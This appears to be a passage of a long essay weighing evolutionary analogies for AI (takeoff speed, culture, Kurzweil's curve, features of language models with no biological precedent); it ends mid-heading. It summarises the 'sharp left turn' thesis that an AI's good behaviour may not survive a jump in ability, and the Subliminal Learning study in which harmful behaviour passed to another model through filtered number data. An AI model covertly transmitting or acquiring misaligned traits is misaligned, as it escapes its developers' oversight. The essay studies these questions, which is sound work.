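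Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this position. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should think of yourself as a random member of the class of observers. If that class contains only beings as intelligent as humans, they all find that intelligence evolved, so the discovery favours neither hypothesis. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many observers, so this rule makes easy evolution almost certain, even against enormously strong contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The rule also has the odd result that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite world full of observers like us must end up certain of it.

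Octopuses and crows provide evidence that avoids the problem, because human observers would exist whether or not these animals were clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These animals are evidence that evolution can produce a fair amount of intelligence without extraordinary luck. But humans, octopuses and crows all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons might have been the step that required luck. No other living lineage has reached the human level, though humans may have taken the place that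 a rival would have filled.

Luck may have played a huge part in the origin of complex cells, but the timing of events also suggests that it probably played a much smaller one between apes and people. Yudkowsky illustrates a result of Hanson's with lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes far longer than five hours on average, so nearly all the lockpickers fail. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one is ten times harder than another, because anyone who spent much longer on the hard one ran out of time. If the evolution of intelligence involved several very improbable steps, they should likewise be spread fairly evenly over the Earth's 4.5 billion years. The few million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and modern people are too short for such a step.

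Even so, engineers may not be able to simply repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate about 10^25 neurons, roughly the number in all the world's animals, over a billion years of evolution. To finish within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The best supercomputer of 2012 managed 10^16, and today's best are only a few hundred times faster. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for resistance to parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

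In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted that these worries raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role". He now relied mainly on the argument that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Engineers instead trained neural networks on text that people had already written, which let them skip most of the work of repeating evolution or emulating a brain. Chalmers was right that intelligence needs no ingredient that only evolution could supply, but AI's recent results in mathematics are more direct evidence than octopus intelligence that machines can do difficult intellectual work.

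### From apes to humans

People still disagree about how far and how fast machines will surpass humans. Yudkowsky thinks human ancestry offers some evidence. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but humans have been to the Moon, and getting there did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect it to if each improvement to a brain made the next much harder to find.

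He supports this with two arguments about how evolution works. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better wiring had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, their brains should have shrunk. Instead they grew, much as people who buy efficient light bulbs sometimes use more light, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it required.

A mutation that gives its bearer a small reproductive advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it does. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is about 875 generations, or more than 20,000 years. Reducing the advantage to 0.03% lowers the chance to 0.06% and lengthens the time to about two million years. If improvements to the brain had become much less useful as brains got better, nearly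 all of them would have disappeared by chance and brain evolution would have stalled.

Yudkowsky then imagines a machine that redesigns its own mind. Natural selection did not get better at improving the brain over time, but each successful redesign would give the machine more intelligence to apply to the next. He argues that if constant, unintelligent selection pressure produced steady gains, a process guided by growing intelligence should produce an intelligence explosion.

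The inference about diminishing returns is fairly good, though Yudkowsky himself mentions how it could fail. If our ancestors preferred the cleverest available mate, a tiny gain in intelligence could have led to many more offspring, and the mutations would have kept spreading even as each added less to intelligence. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time. The data also come from a single species.

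A more serious weakness is that the predicted explosion depends on minds using their improved intelligence to improve themselves further, which has no counterpart in human evolution. Fossils may help us estimate how hard it was for natural selection to produce human intelligence, but not how well a mind would do at redesigning itself.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff, rejects the comparison for another reason. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he argued that evolution selected for leaving more descendants, not for technological ability. For most of that time, being slightly better at using tools or teaching did little to help a chimpanzee's family. An ability that isn't being selected for can change suddenly as a side effect of some other change. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find each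 improvement soon after it becomes possible.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks this argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution missed an easy gain because it was not selecting for culture. The second is whether people will keep finding all the simple and powerful changes to their AI systems, or will miss some too. In the discussion below the section *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a commenter replies that what is being selected for matters more than the skill of the searcher, because culture brought little immediate gain in fitness, but it is obviously useful, and developers select for what is useful.

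So far, the record of AI fits Christiano's argument better than Yudkowsky's. The largest recent jump in METR's measurements put a model months ahead of the trend, a far smaller leap than the one from chimpanzees to humans. But developers aim at usefulness somewhat less directly than Christiano suggests. The first stage of training rewards a language model for predicting text, and skills such as translation and arithmetic emerged as by-products. Some of those skills improved abruptly, as Christiano would expect of traits that nobody was selecting for.

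### How much of the leap was culture

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion by Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but probably did not prepare it properly, and so may have slowly poisoned themselves. The only member of their party to survive there was a man the Yandruwandha took in. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the story to argue that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to cultural evolution, since Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked the local knowledge built up over several thousand years.

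Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a related idea in a 2007 study in *Science*. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
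|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at dealing with objects and much worse at using a stick to reach a reward, but they were much better at learning by watching. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills that let children absorb what their group knows, and that general intelligence follows from this.

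The experiment has two limitations. A child of two and a half has most of its mental growth still to come, and an adult human would easily beat an adult chimpanzee at the physical tasks. That later gain comes partly from culture and partly from continued brain development. The apes also had to read the social signals of another species. Still, the results make it hard to argue that humans begin life with a large general advantage in reasoning and that culture merely followed from it.

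If culture explains most of the leap, the consequences for AI are uncertain. Yudkowsky considers whether starting to accumulate knowledge is a one-time gain, which a better brain could not repeat because humans have already made it. He answers that people may have achieved only 1% of what is possible in passing on knowledge. A teacher needs years to pass on a skill and never passes on all of it, while an AI can copy everything it has learned to a thousand others. He grants that going from nothing to 1% might matter more than going from 1% to 99%, but notes that the printing press only improved how knowledge was passed on and still seems to have changed the world more than writing did.

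He also doubts that culture is the full explanation. He thinks that chimpanzees whose brains were wired together to share every skill would still not understand linear algebra in a million years. This seems right, and it means that neither individual intelligence nor culture would have been enough without the other. No one can therefore work out how much each contributed to the Moon landing, or use the landing to calculate what a larger artificial brain would achieve on its own.

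### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a more alarming lesson from human history. He predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point spread to many fields at once, much as human intelligence, which evolved on the savannah, also turned out to work for physics. He expected that the good behaviour the AI had learned in training would not carry over to those fields, and he called this moment the "sharp left turn". He compared it to the way natural selection "trained" humans to have descendants. For a long time human desires served that end, but then people became clever enough to invent contraception, and their behaviour diverged from what selection had favoured while their abilities kept growing.

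This is a claim about both a jump in ability and a break between ability and good behaviour. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope mainly attacks the evidence for the jump. As he describes the argument he rejects, evolution built brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution had been able to add them. The procedure that trains an AI would likewise build an inner learner that soon gained abilities faster than the training could add them.

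Pope replies that almost everything an animal learned died with it, because genes do not record what a brain has learned. If a brain adjusts its connections just twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in twenty years, while evolution adjusts the genome once in that time. Culture let humans keep some of what they learned, and progress sped up because so much learning had previously been lost. AI training has no similar loss to recover, since the training procedure changes the network directly and the network keeps the result. Pope thinks rapid progress could still come from AI that helps with research or generates its own training data, but he denies that human history is evidence for a sharp turn.

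This objection is excellent by Bartha's tests, because it identifies the cause of the original leap, which is missing from the new case. However, chimpanzees also depend on what they learn from each other, and one raised without its elders would probably die in the wild. So culture did not begin with humans, although only humans seem to have built on it without limit.

Defenders of the comparison think the two situations match closely except that AI moves much faster. In a more specific reply in 2025, the neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that humans were special because they could work out new things without a teacher, test them and build on the results. An AI that could do the same would no longer depend on human examples, and its makers' guidance might cover less and less of what it did. On this view, the waste that Pope describes matters little, because the danger comes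 from open-ended learning, whatever first made it possible.

AI may also waste more of what it learns than Pope allows. Erden (2025) points out in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that a language model can adapt to new information during a conversation without any lasting change to its parameters. If it spends six hours finding out why a company's software keeps crashing, the next copy may have to start again. Developers already preserve some of what models learn by giving agents written notes and by training new models on the successful work of old ones. Because they have been doing so gradually, a sudden leap like the one in human history looks less likely, but a much better way of keeping this knowledge could still bring a large gain. It is unclear whether good behaviour would survive that gain, but developers can at least test for it and retrain the model, which natural selection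 could not do when people invented contraception.

### The milestones on Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's argument does not require a leap. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer, with how many years ago each happened on the horizontal axis and how many years passed before the next on the vertical axis. Each step on either axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps shrinking from about a billion years to decades. Kurzweil concludes that the line leads to the Singularity.

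The biologist P. Z. Myers accused Kurzweil of choosing the events to fit the line. Kurzweil could answer that he had also plotted fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and that these show the same trend. Most of the people who compiled them presumably had no interest in the Singularity. But they were all looking back from the present, and that may be enough to produce the line. If you list four memorable events in your life that happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 days ago, the gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 days, which make a perfect straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The line appears because you remember recent events in more detail, not because your life has been accelerating.

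Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that such a line leads up to the present no matter when someone draws it. A monk in the year 1000 who gave as much space to recent kings as to ancient empires could have concluded that a singularity was due in his own lifetime. The biological milestones have a similar bias. Many of them mark ever smaller groups to which humans belong, from mammals to primates to apes to the genus *Homo*, and milestones chosen the same way for octopuses would seem to speed up towards octopuses.

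Erden offers a more careful version of the argument. He defines the singularity as a period when major breakthroughs come so quickly that the human condition changes fundamentally within a lifetime, and he sees it as a continuation of an acceleration that began with life. His milestones are:

| Event | Approximate date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.5–4 billion years ago | – |
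| First cells with complex internal structure | 2–2.5 billion years ago | 1.5 billion years |
| First multicellular organisms | 1 billion years ago | 1.25 billion years |
| First vertebrates | 500 million years ago | 500 million years |
| Genus *Homo* | 3 million years ago | 500 million years |

The dates alone show only mild acceleration, and none between the last two gaps. Erden acknowledges that the intervals are comparable. He thinks the acceleration lies in how much more complex and versatile organisms became in each one, but he gives no measure of complexity to check this against. The pattern also depends on which events are listed. Adding the first mammals, about 225 million years ago, and the first primates, about 60 million years ago, splits the last gap into steadily shorter gaps of 275, 165 and 57 million years.

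Erden proposes a cause for the acceleration, which gives his version an advantage over one that only plots a trend. He argues that evolution speeds up because it can reuse what it has already produced. In one experiment, biologists switched on a single gene in the wrong part of a fruit fly, and an eye-like structure with light-sensitive cells grew on its wing. The structure could not see, but it grew without an eye having to evolve again. Engineers reuse old parts in much the same way, which is a real connection between evolution and engineering. But reuse can also slow change, because a part that everything else depends on becomes hard to alter.

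Erden does not think existing AI can continue the trend. He argues that neural networks overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, so they cannot keep building on themselves as evolution does, and that the singularity will require a different design. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against this view. Today's models help people train their successors, and each successor starts from better methods and data even if no single network keeps learning.

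Kurzweil and Yudkowsky draw conflicting lessons from the rise of humans, and they cannot both be right. Kurzweil treats it as one more point on a smooth trend, while Yudkowsky treats it as the best reason to expect a break from smooth trends. Yudkowsky warns that when everyone finds a different precedent obvious, they are probably extrapolating too far from past experience.

### Claims that need no precedent in evolution

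These arguments weaken if AI is unlike anything that evolved. Anyone who still uses them would need to at least name a cause that operates in both biological evolution and AI development, and explain why the differences between the two do not interfere with it.

Chalmers's argument requires the least resemblance between artificial and evolved minds. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, which was useful to know even though aeroplanes do not flap their wings. But superintelligence has no such natural example, since no known animal is more intelligent than we are. Yudkowsky's argument requires a closer resemblance, because the ease of improving an ape's brain is evidence about artificial minds only if the two improve in similar ways. The sharp left turn argument requires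 an AI to learn and acquire its aims much as humans did.

Several claims about the Singularity don't depend on these evolutionary arguments. Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether better machines are better at designing machines, which people can now measure at AI companies. Chalmers restates Good's argument without using the word "intelligence". His version requires only an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Vinge's claim that technology could plausibly produce superhuman minds can also rest on what existing systems do. Kurzweil would have to give up the first four billion years of his curve, but he could keep the falling price of computing, which doesn't require him to choose milestones.

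If we can learn little about AI from evolution, that might even strengthen the claim that AI's behavior is unpredictable, because forecasters would have less evidence to work from. They would have to discard Vinge's comparison with the rise of humankind, for example.

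## What it would mean for an intelligence to have no biological analogue

Arguments from evolution to AI fail if AI is too unlike anything that evolved, but nothing is simply like or unlike something else. A dolphin resembles a shark in shape and a cow in ancestry. A biological analogue is a living system that resembles an artificial one in some stated respect, so someone who claims that AI has no analogue needs to name the respect. People usually mean one of five things:

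- Origin: nothing alive came about in the way the AI did.
- Inner mechanism: the AI gets its results by steps that no brain or body uses.
- Organisation: no living thing has parts, copies and boundaries that fit together as the AI's do.
- Ability: the AI can do something that no living thing can.
- Role in the living world: nothing alive depends on other living things, or affects them, in the way the AI does.

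A pocket calculator's mechanism has no close biological analogue, since no known animal adds in binary, but its ability is just a faster and more reliable version of people's ability to do arithmetic. Today's language models most clearly lack an analogue in their origin. People wrote the text the models were trained on, designed the training and chose its goal. No animal came about that way, although people partly shaped dogs by choosing which ones to breed.

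The role of language models has a partial precedent in biology. A model runs only while people supply it with chips and electricity, and people keep the models they find useful. Some ants have farmed fungus in a similar relationship for about sixty million years, and the fungus that leafcutter ants grow now depends on them. Unlike language models, however, the fungus does not do intellectual work such as giving legal advice.

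### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers map all the possible kinds of mind instead of arguing about which things have one. He rejected both a single line between minds and everything else and a smooth scale from thermostats to people. He expected many separate divisions, which is hard to reconcile with ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence. Researchers would describe what different minds can do and explain which mechanisms let them do it. Sloman later argued in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* that researchers should also study the niches minds occupy, meaning the sets of requirements that minds meet.

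*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many. Only finitely many species have ever lived, so on this view most possible minds have no biological counterpart, though this does not show that anyone has built such a mind.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan (2018) describes a space that includes minds that could have evolved but never did. Vertebrates have four limbs because their fish ancestors had two pairs of fins, so the lack of six-legged horses is probably an accident of history. Horses with wheels would be much harder to evolve, because a wheel has to turn freely and a living one would still need blood vessels and nerves. An AI might likewise be new either because evolution happened to take another course or because evolution could hardly have produced it.

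In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024), Shanahan is mainly interested in whether it could ever make sense to call such minds conscious, but his comparisons are useful even without that question. He treats the octopus as a moderately exotic case. It looks strange but turns out to be curious and sometimes playful, and people came to understand it better by watching its behaviour and studying its nervous system. Britain recognised octopuses in law as sentient in 2022. By contrast, a language model sounds like a person but works in a way that Shanahan calls "radically exotic". He considers it more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, because we share a common ancestry with those animals and, like them, have bodies.

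### Seven features that seem unprecedented

A language model consists of a file of numbers called weights, usually many billions of them, and a fairly short program that uses them to produce text. Training adjusts the weights, so the file contains everything the model learned in training. Of the seven features below, all but learning from text follow from this.

| Feature | How it works | Nearest living case | What remains different |
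|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying of a trained mind | Someone copies the file | Marbled crayfish, all clones of one female; flatworms that regrow from a tail | Clones share genes but not learning, and the worms keep only traces of it |
| Inheritance of everything learned | Developers start a new model from the old weights | Human culture; bacteria that keep pieces of viral DNA | Culture passes on only part of what people know, and the bacteria only one kind of lesson |
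| Merging of models | Developers average the weights of two related models | Gene transfer between bacteria; slime moulds that fuse | Bacteria exchange genes, not learning, and the slime moulds share one simple habit |
| Direct editing | Researchers change chosen weights, or the activity they produce | A wasp that stings a cockroach's brain | The wasp can make only one kind of change |
| Thousands of identical copies at work | Many computers run the same weights on separate tasks | Insect colonies; siphonophores; a wasp egg that splits into thousands of larvae | Each copy also shares everything learned in training |
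| Pausing and restarting | A computer saves the state of the calculation and loads it later | Dormancy; frozen roundworms that remember a smell | Animals cannot stop in mid-action or go back to an earlier state |
| Learning from a civilisation's text | Training on trillions of words | Children who learn from other people and from books | No person could read so much, and people start with a body and a world |

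Several living cases come close. Some bacteria that survive an attack by a virus keep a short piece of the virus's DNA in their own genome, and their descendants can recognise the virus. The descendants thus inherit something that an individual acquired during its life.

The jewel wasp stings particular parts of a cockroach's brain, after which the cockroach can walk but rarely starts walking on its own. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a burrow and lays an egg on it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers similarly changed the behavior of a version of Claude by intervening inside it. They found a pattern of activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, and the model then brought the bridge into almost every conversation. The researchers could also turn the pattern back down by any amount.

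Siphonophores, such as the Portuguese man-of-war, consist of many genetically identical bodies that grow from one fertilised egg and stay attached. Some catch food, some digest it and others reproduce. Copies of a language model are not attached to each other and start without this division of labour, although developers can assign them different jobs.

Dormancy is a good biological analogue for pausing a language model, but the timing differs. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) compares language models with a cook boiling a pan and a child catching a ball, whose brains have to keep up with the world. A computer can stop a language model between two words, do something else for a month, and then resume with no effect on the answer. This difference matters less for an agent buying a train ticket, since the train will leave whether or not the agent is running.

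Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read them. But the content is human, and agents find unexpected uses for it. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) examined the first twelve days of Moltbook, the social network for agents, and looked closely at three accounts whose timing ruled out a person typing. Lewis found that agents had adapted a practice from Islamic scholarship, where a saying of the Prophet carries a list of everyone who passed it on. The agents used it to check whether a memory or a piece of software was trustworthy.

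Life has had something like an AI model's file of weights for about four billion years. Cells copy DNA very accurately, and it does not matter much which atoms carry the sequence. In 2010 Craig Venter's team chemically synthesized a bacterium's genome from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into another cell, which then used the new genes. In AI, learned knowledge can also be copied this way, which in living things is mostly true only of genes.

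### Copying a trained mind

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second can copy it in about two minutes. The copy includes everything the model has learned, whereas identical twins each have to learn Italian for themselves.

Flatworms come closest to an exception. Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin reported in 2013 that they had trained some to feel safe eating in a dish with a rough floor. They then cut off the worms' heads and waited about two weeks for new heads and brains to grow. The regrown worms showed no clear sign of remembering at first, but after a brief reminder they started eating sooner than untrained worms did. If this is right, some trace of the training survived outside the brain. This is far from copying a mind, since the trace was faint and concerned one simple preference.

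Evolution probably could not have produced exact copying of a trained brain, because even a simple version would need most of the copying machinery before it was useful. Evolution has not produced horses with wheels for much the same reason. An animal would need some way to read the strength of each connection in its brain and set the matching connection in another brain to the same value. A human brain has about a hundred trillion connections, and the body contains no list of them.

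Copying also makes it hard to count minds. Shanahan lists several things a language model's "I" might refer to, including the weights, the program running on a particular set of computers, and a single conversation. He concludes that people don't have to choose one, because different uses suit different occasions. Biologists have long had a similar problem. They can call a siphonophore one animal or a colony of many, and an aspen grove with a single root system may look like thousands of trees.

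No animal can relive an earlier moment, but a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation with a language model, give a different reply and follow a new branch without destroying the old one. The user can also edit the record, join it to another conversation, or have a different model continue it, none of which is possible with a living thing's experience.

Much of what makes one agent different from another is stored outside the model's weights. Lewis describes how OpenClaw keeps an agent's character and memory in text files, which the agent reads each time it starts up and can rewrite. Any language model can use these files, so an owner can replace the model and keep the agent's memories. Two agents with identical weights can also act very differently if their files differ. Copying an agent therefore requires copying its files as well as its model.

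### Merging two minds into one

In the simplest kind of merging, developers average the corresponding weights of two models that started with the same weights but then had different further training. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in the other, it becomes 0.40. Surprisingly, the merged model can still work. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged several versions of an image-recognition model and found that the result could be more accurate than the best single version.

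The method works because the models have a common ancestor, so corresponding weights still do similar jobs. Two networks that started from different random weights may do the same job in different places. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) note in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks of the same design are often compatible once researchers reorder their parts to match. The merged model has some of the abilities of each, but may not have all of them, because changes that helped one model can interfere with those that helped the other.

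Sexual reproduction and gene transfer between bacteria also combine material from separate sources. A bacterium can pick up antibiotic resistance from an unrelated neighbour, so in one respect bacteria are more flexible than models. But both processes pass on genes rather than learned knowledge, so the child of a pianist and a chemist is born knowing neither music nor chemistry.

A better analogue is a yellow slime mould, *Physarum polycephalum*, which is a single enormous cell with no neurons. David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour reported in 2016 that they had taught slime moulds to cross a bridge covered with salt, which they normally avoid, at a concentration that does them no harm. The researchers let trained slime moulds fuse with untrained ones and separated them three hours later. The previously untrained ones then crossed the salt much as the trained ones did, so merging bodies had transferred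 a learned habit. Later experiments from the same laboratory suggest that the memory may consist largely of the salt itself, because trained slime moulds absorb salt and injecting salt into untrained ones has a similar effect.

Animals with nervous systems can occasionally merge too. In 2024 Kei Jokura and colleagues found that two injured comb jellies, which look like jellyfish, could fuse overnight. When the researchers poked one half, the whole body flinched. But nobody has shown that fused comb jellies share anything they have learned. Merging is therefore only partly new as a form of organisation, since bodies and even nervous systems can join, but it seems to be new in what it can combine. No living things have ever combined anything as complex as two professions' worth of knowledge by merging.

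### Whether networks and brains come to resemble each other

All of this concerns what people can do with a trained network from outside. Inside, networks and brains might still have much in common if they represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or words. They also suggested that brains and machines might converge because they face the same basic problem, much as octopuses and humans both evolved eyes with lenses.

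To test this, researchers check whether two networks represent the same things as similar. Huh and colleagues found which Wikipedia pictures a vision model placed nearest to each other, did the same for the pictures' captions with a language model, and counted the matches. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its groupings matched those of the vision models. They also compared 78 vision models with each other, and those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

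Some of this likeness came from how it was measured. Larger models can score higher on certain measures even if they have nothing in common, because they have more numbers to compare and more layers to choose the best match from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. After they corrected the scores for 204 pairs of models, the correlation between one measure of overall likeness and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

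*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) made the neighbour test harder by adding more pictures and captions. A vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pairs, but only 0.08 among 15 million. Given a photograph of a car, for example, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still matched each other much better. The paper compares the two kinds of model to animals with overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular species perceives it, such as a bat's world of echoes or a tick's world of warmth.

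Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think these studies disagree largely because some use stricter tests than others. Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million pictures requires much finer agreement than finding them among a thousand, so scores should drop somewhat on the larger set. They also show that the correction for choosing among layers can itself remove a trend. They consider it an open question whether networks converge overall.

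Systems might also converge for reasons that have little to do with reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more alike before training (0.864) than after it (0.612). Their shared design seems to account for much of the likeness, though Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of measure can be inflated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar structure may partly reflect chance correlations, and that researchers also need to show how each system uses its representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), however, calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", even for the human brain.

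The evidence from brains is mixed as well. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of one vision model and compared them with brain recordings of people looking at pictures, eight in a brain scanner and four wearing sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. For the largest model, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity in the scanner rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and reached 0.45 in the best-matching spot. These numbers are low partly because brain recordings are noisy. The order of processing matched far better. The model's early layers corresponded to the brain's early responses and its late layers to late ones, with a correlation of 0.96. Larger models resembled brains slightly more, as did models trained on photographs of ordinary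 human surroundings instead of satellite images or pictures of cells.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examines how well vision models predict the activity of neurons in monkeys. As models got better at naming objects, they also got better at predicting the neurons, until they could name about 70% of the objects in a standard test. After that, more accurate models tended to predict the neurons less well. One model from 2023 was better than people at naming objects, but it predicted the neurons no better than a small model from 2019. The newer models often relied on clues such as backgrounds and watermarks, which people mostly ignore.

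These two studies are more compatible than they seem. Raugel and colleagues varied the size and training of one kind of model, while Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of models built during a decade of competition over accuracy. Both suggest that how closely a network resembles a brain depends on what it has to learn and the data it learns from. Linsley and colleagues also made their models more brain-like by training them to look where people look. Silicon itself therefore does not cause the divergence, contrary to Kelly's argument on The Technium that only something very similar to living tissue will think much as people do.

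### How a model adds, and how it passes on a taste for owls

Similar representations can still feed into different procedures. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model whose parts were easier to interpret, followed the activity through it, and checked their account by changing some of that activity in the real model. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other determined that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the paths produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

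The model's way of doing arithmetic is weaker evidence of an alien mechanism than people often suggest. Humans also seem to have separate systems for rough and exact arithmetic. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who knew that two plus two could not be nine but was not sure that it could not be five. Humans also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision. The way the model combines an estimate with an exact last digit looks unusual, but even that might resemble something people do without noticing.

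*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, is much better evidence of difference. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format and used the sequences to train another copy of the original model. The rate at which that copy named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Other traits passed on in the same way. When a model that had learned to give harmful answers wrote the numbers, the copy trained on them gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

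The effect generally disappeared when the two models were of different kinds, so the numbers probably contained no message about owls that models in general could learn. The researchers also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher then changes slightly. If the student takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject, its weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore pick up the teacher's change too.

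Human culture also passes on things that nobody means to teach. A child picks up her parents' accent, for example, but anyone can hear that accent in their speech. Subliminal learning is more like a woman copying out lottery numbers chosen by her identical twin and coming to share her twin's taste in music. No known animal does anything like this. It is a new mechanism of inheritance and, like merging, it depends on a common ancestor.

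### Whether novelty depends on the level of description

Whether AI seems new often depends on how closely researchers examine it. The same vision and language models agree about broad categories but disagree about details, so a researcher will find an analogue if they test only the categories, but not if they test the details. Shi and colleagues make this precise by arranging the tests by strength. If a pair of models passes one test, it must also pass every weaker test, but it may fail a stronger one. On this view, researchers who ask whether two systems represent the world alike should also say how strict their standard is.

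Whether aeroplanes have a biological analogue depends on how generally their flight is described. On The Technium, Kelly calls fixed wings with propellers "alien flying", unknown in biology. But an albatross can glide for hours with its wings held still, and many bacteria swim by spinning a tail with a tiny rotary motor. Aeroplanes are new in combining fixed wings with rotary propulsion, and in using rotary propulsion to fly. At a more general level, all wings generate lift by pushing air downwards.

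Lewis chooses a level of description using a method from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which a researcher first states what she will observe. Lewis observes what agents write and what is in their files, and leaves aside what happens inside the language model. At that level, an agent's description of itself resembles a person's because it starts outside the agent, in text that someone else may have written. Children likewise learn to describe themselves partly from how other people address them. Unlike a person's self-description, the agent's is stored in a file that anyone with access can read.

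The main objection is that whether AI counts as novel then depends on how we describe it, so anyone could choose the level of detail that gives the answer they want. If we describe AI only as "something that processes information", every bacterium is an analogue. If we describe it in enough detail, it has no analogue, but by that standard every snowflake is novel too.

A specific question usually gives people a reason to prefer one level of description to another. Someone who wants to know how fast a computer virus will spread can use much the same equations as for influenza, because the speed depends on how many machines each infected machine infects. But influenza's chemistry won't help anyone remove the virus. Whether the computer virus has a good biological analogue therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison, not on personal preference.

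Some differences matter at nearly every level of description that people have reason to use. For example, Yudkowsky contrasts a teacher, who needs years to pass on a skill, with an AI that can copy everything it has learned. This difference holds whether we describe the AI as electronics, as software or as a worker, though the level of description may determine whether we call it a difference in kind.

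### Whether a new combination is a new kind

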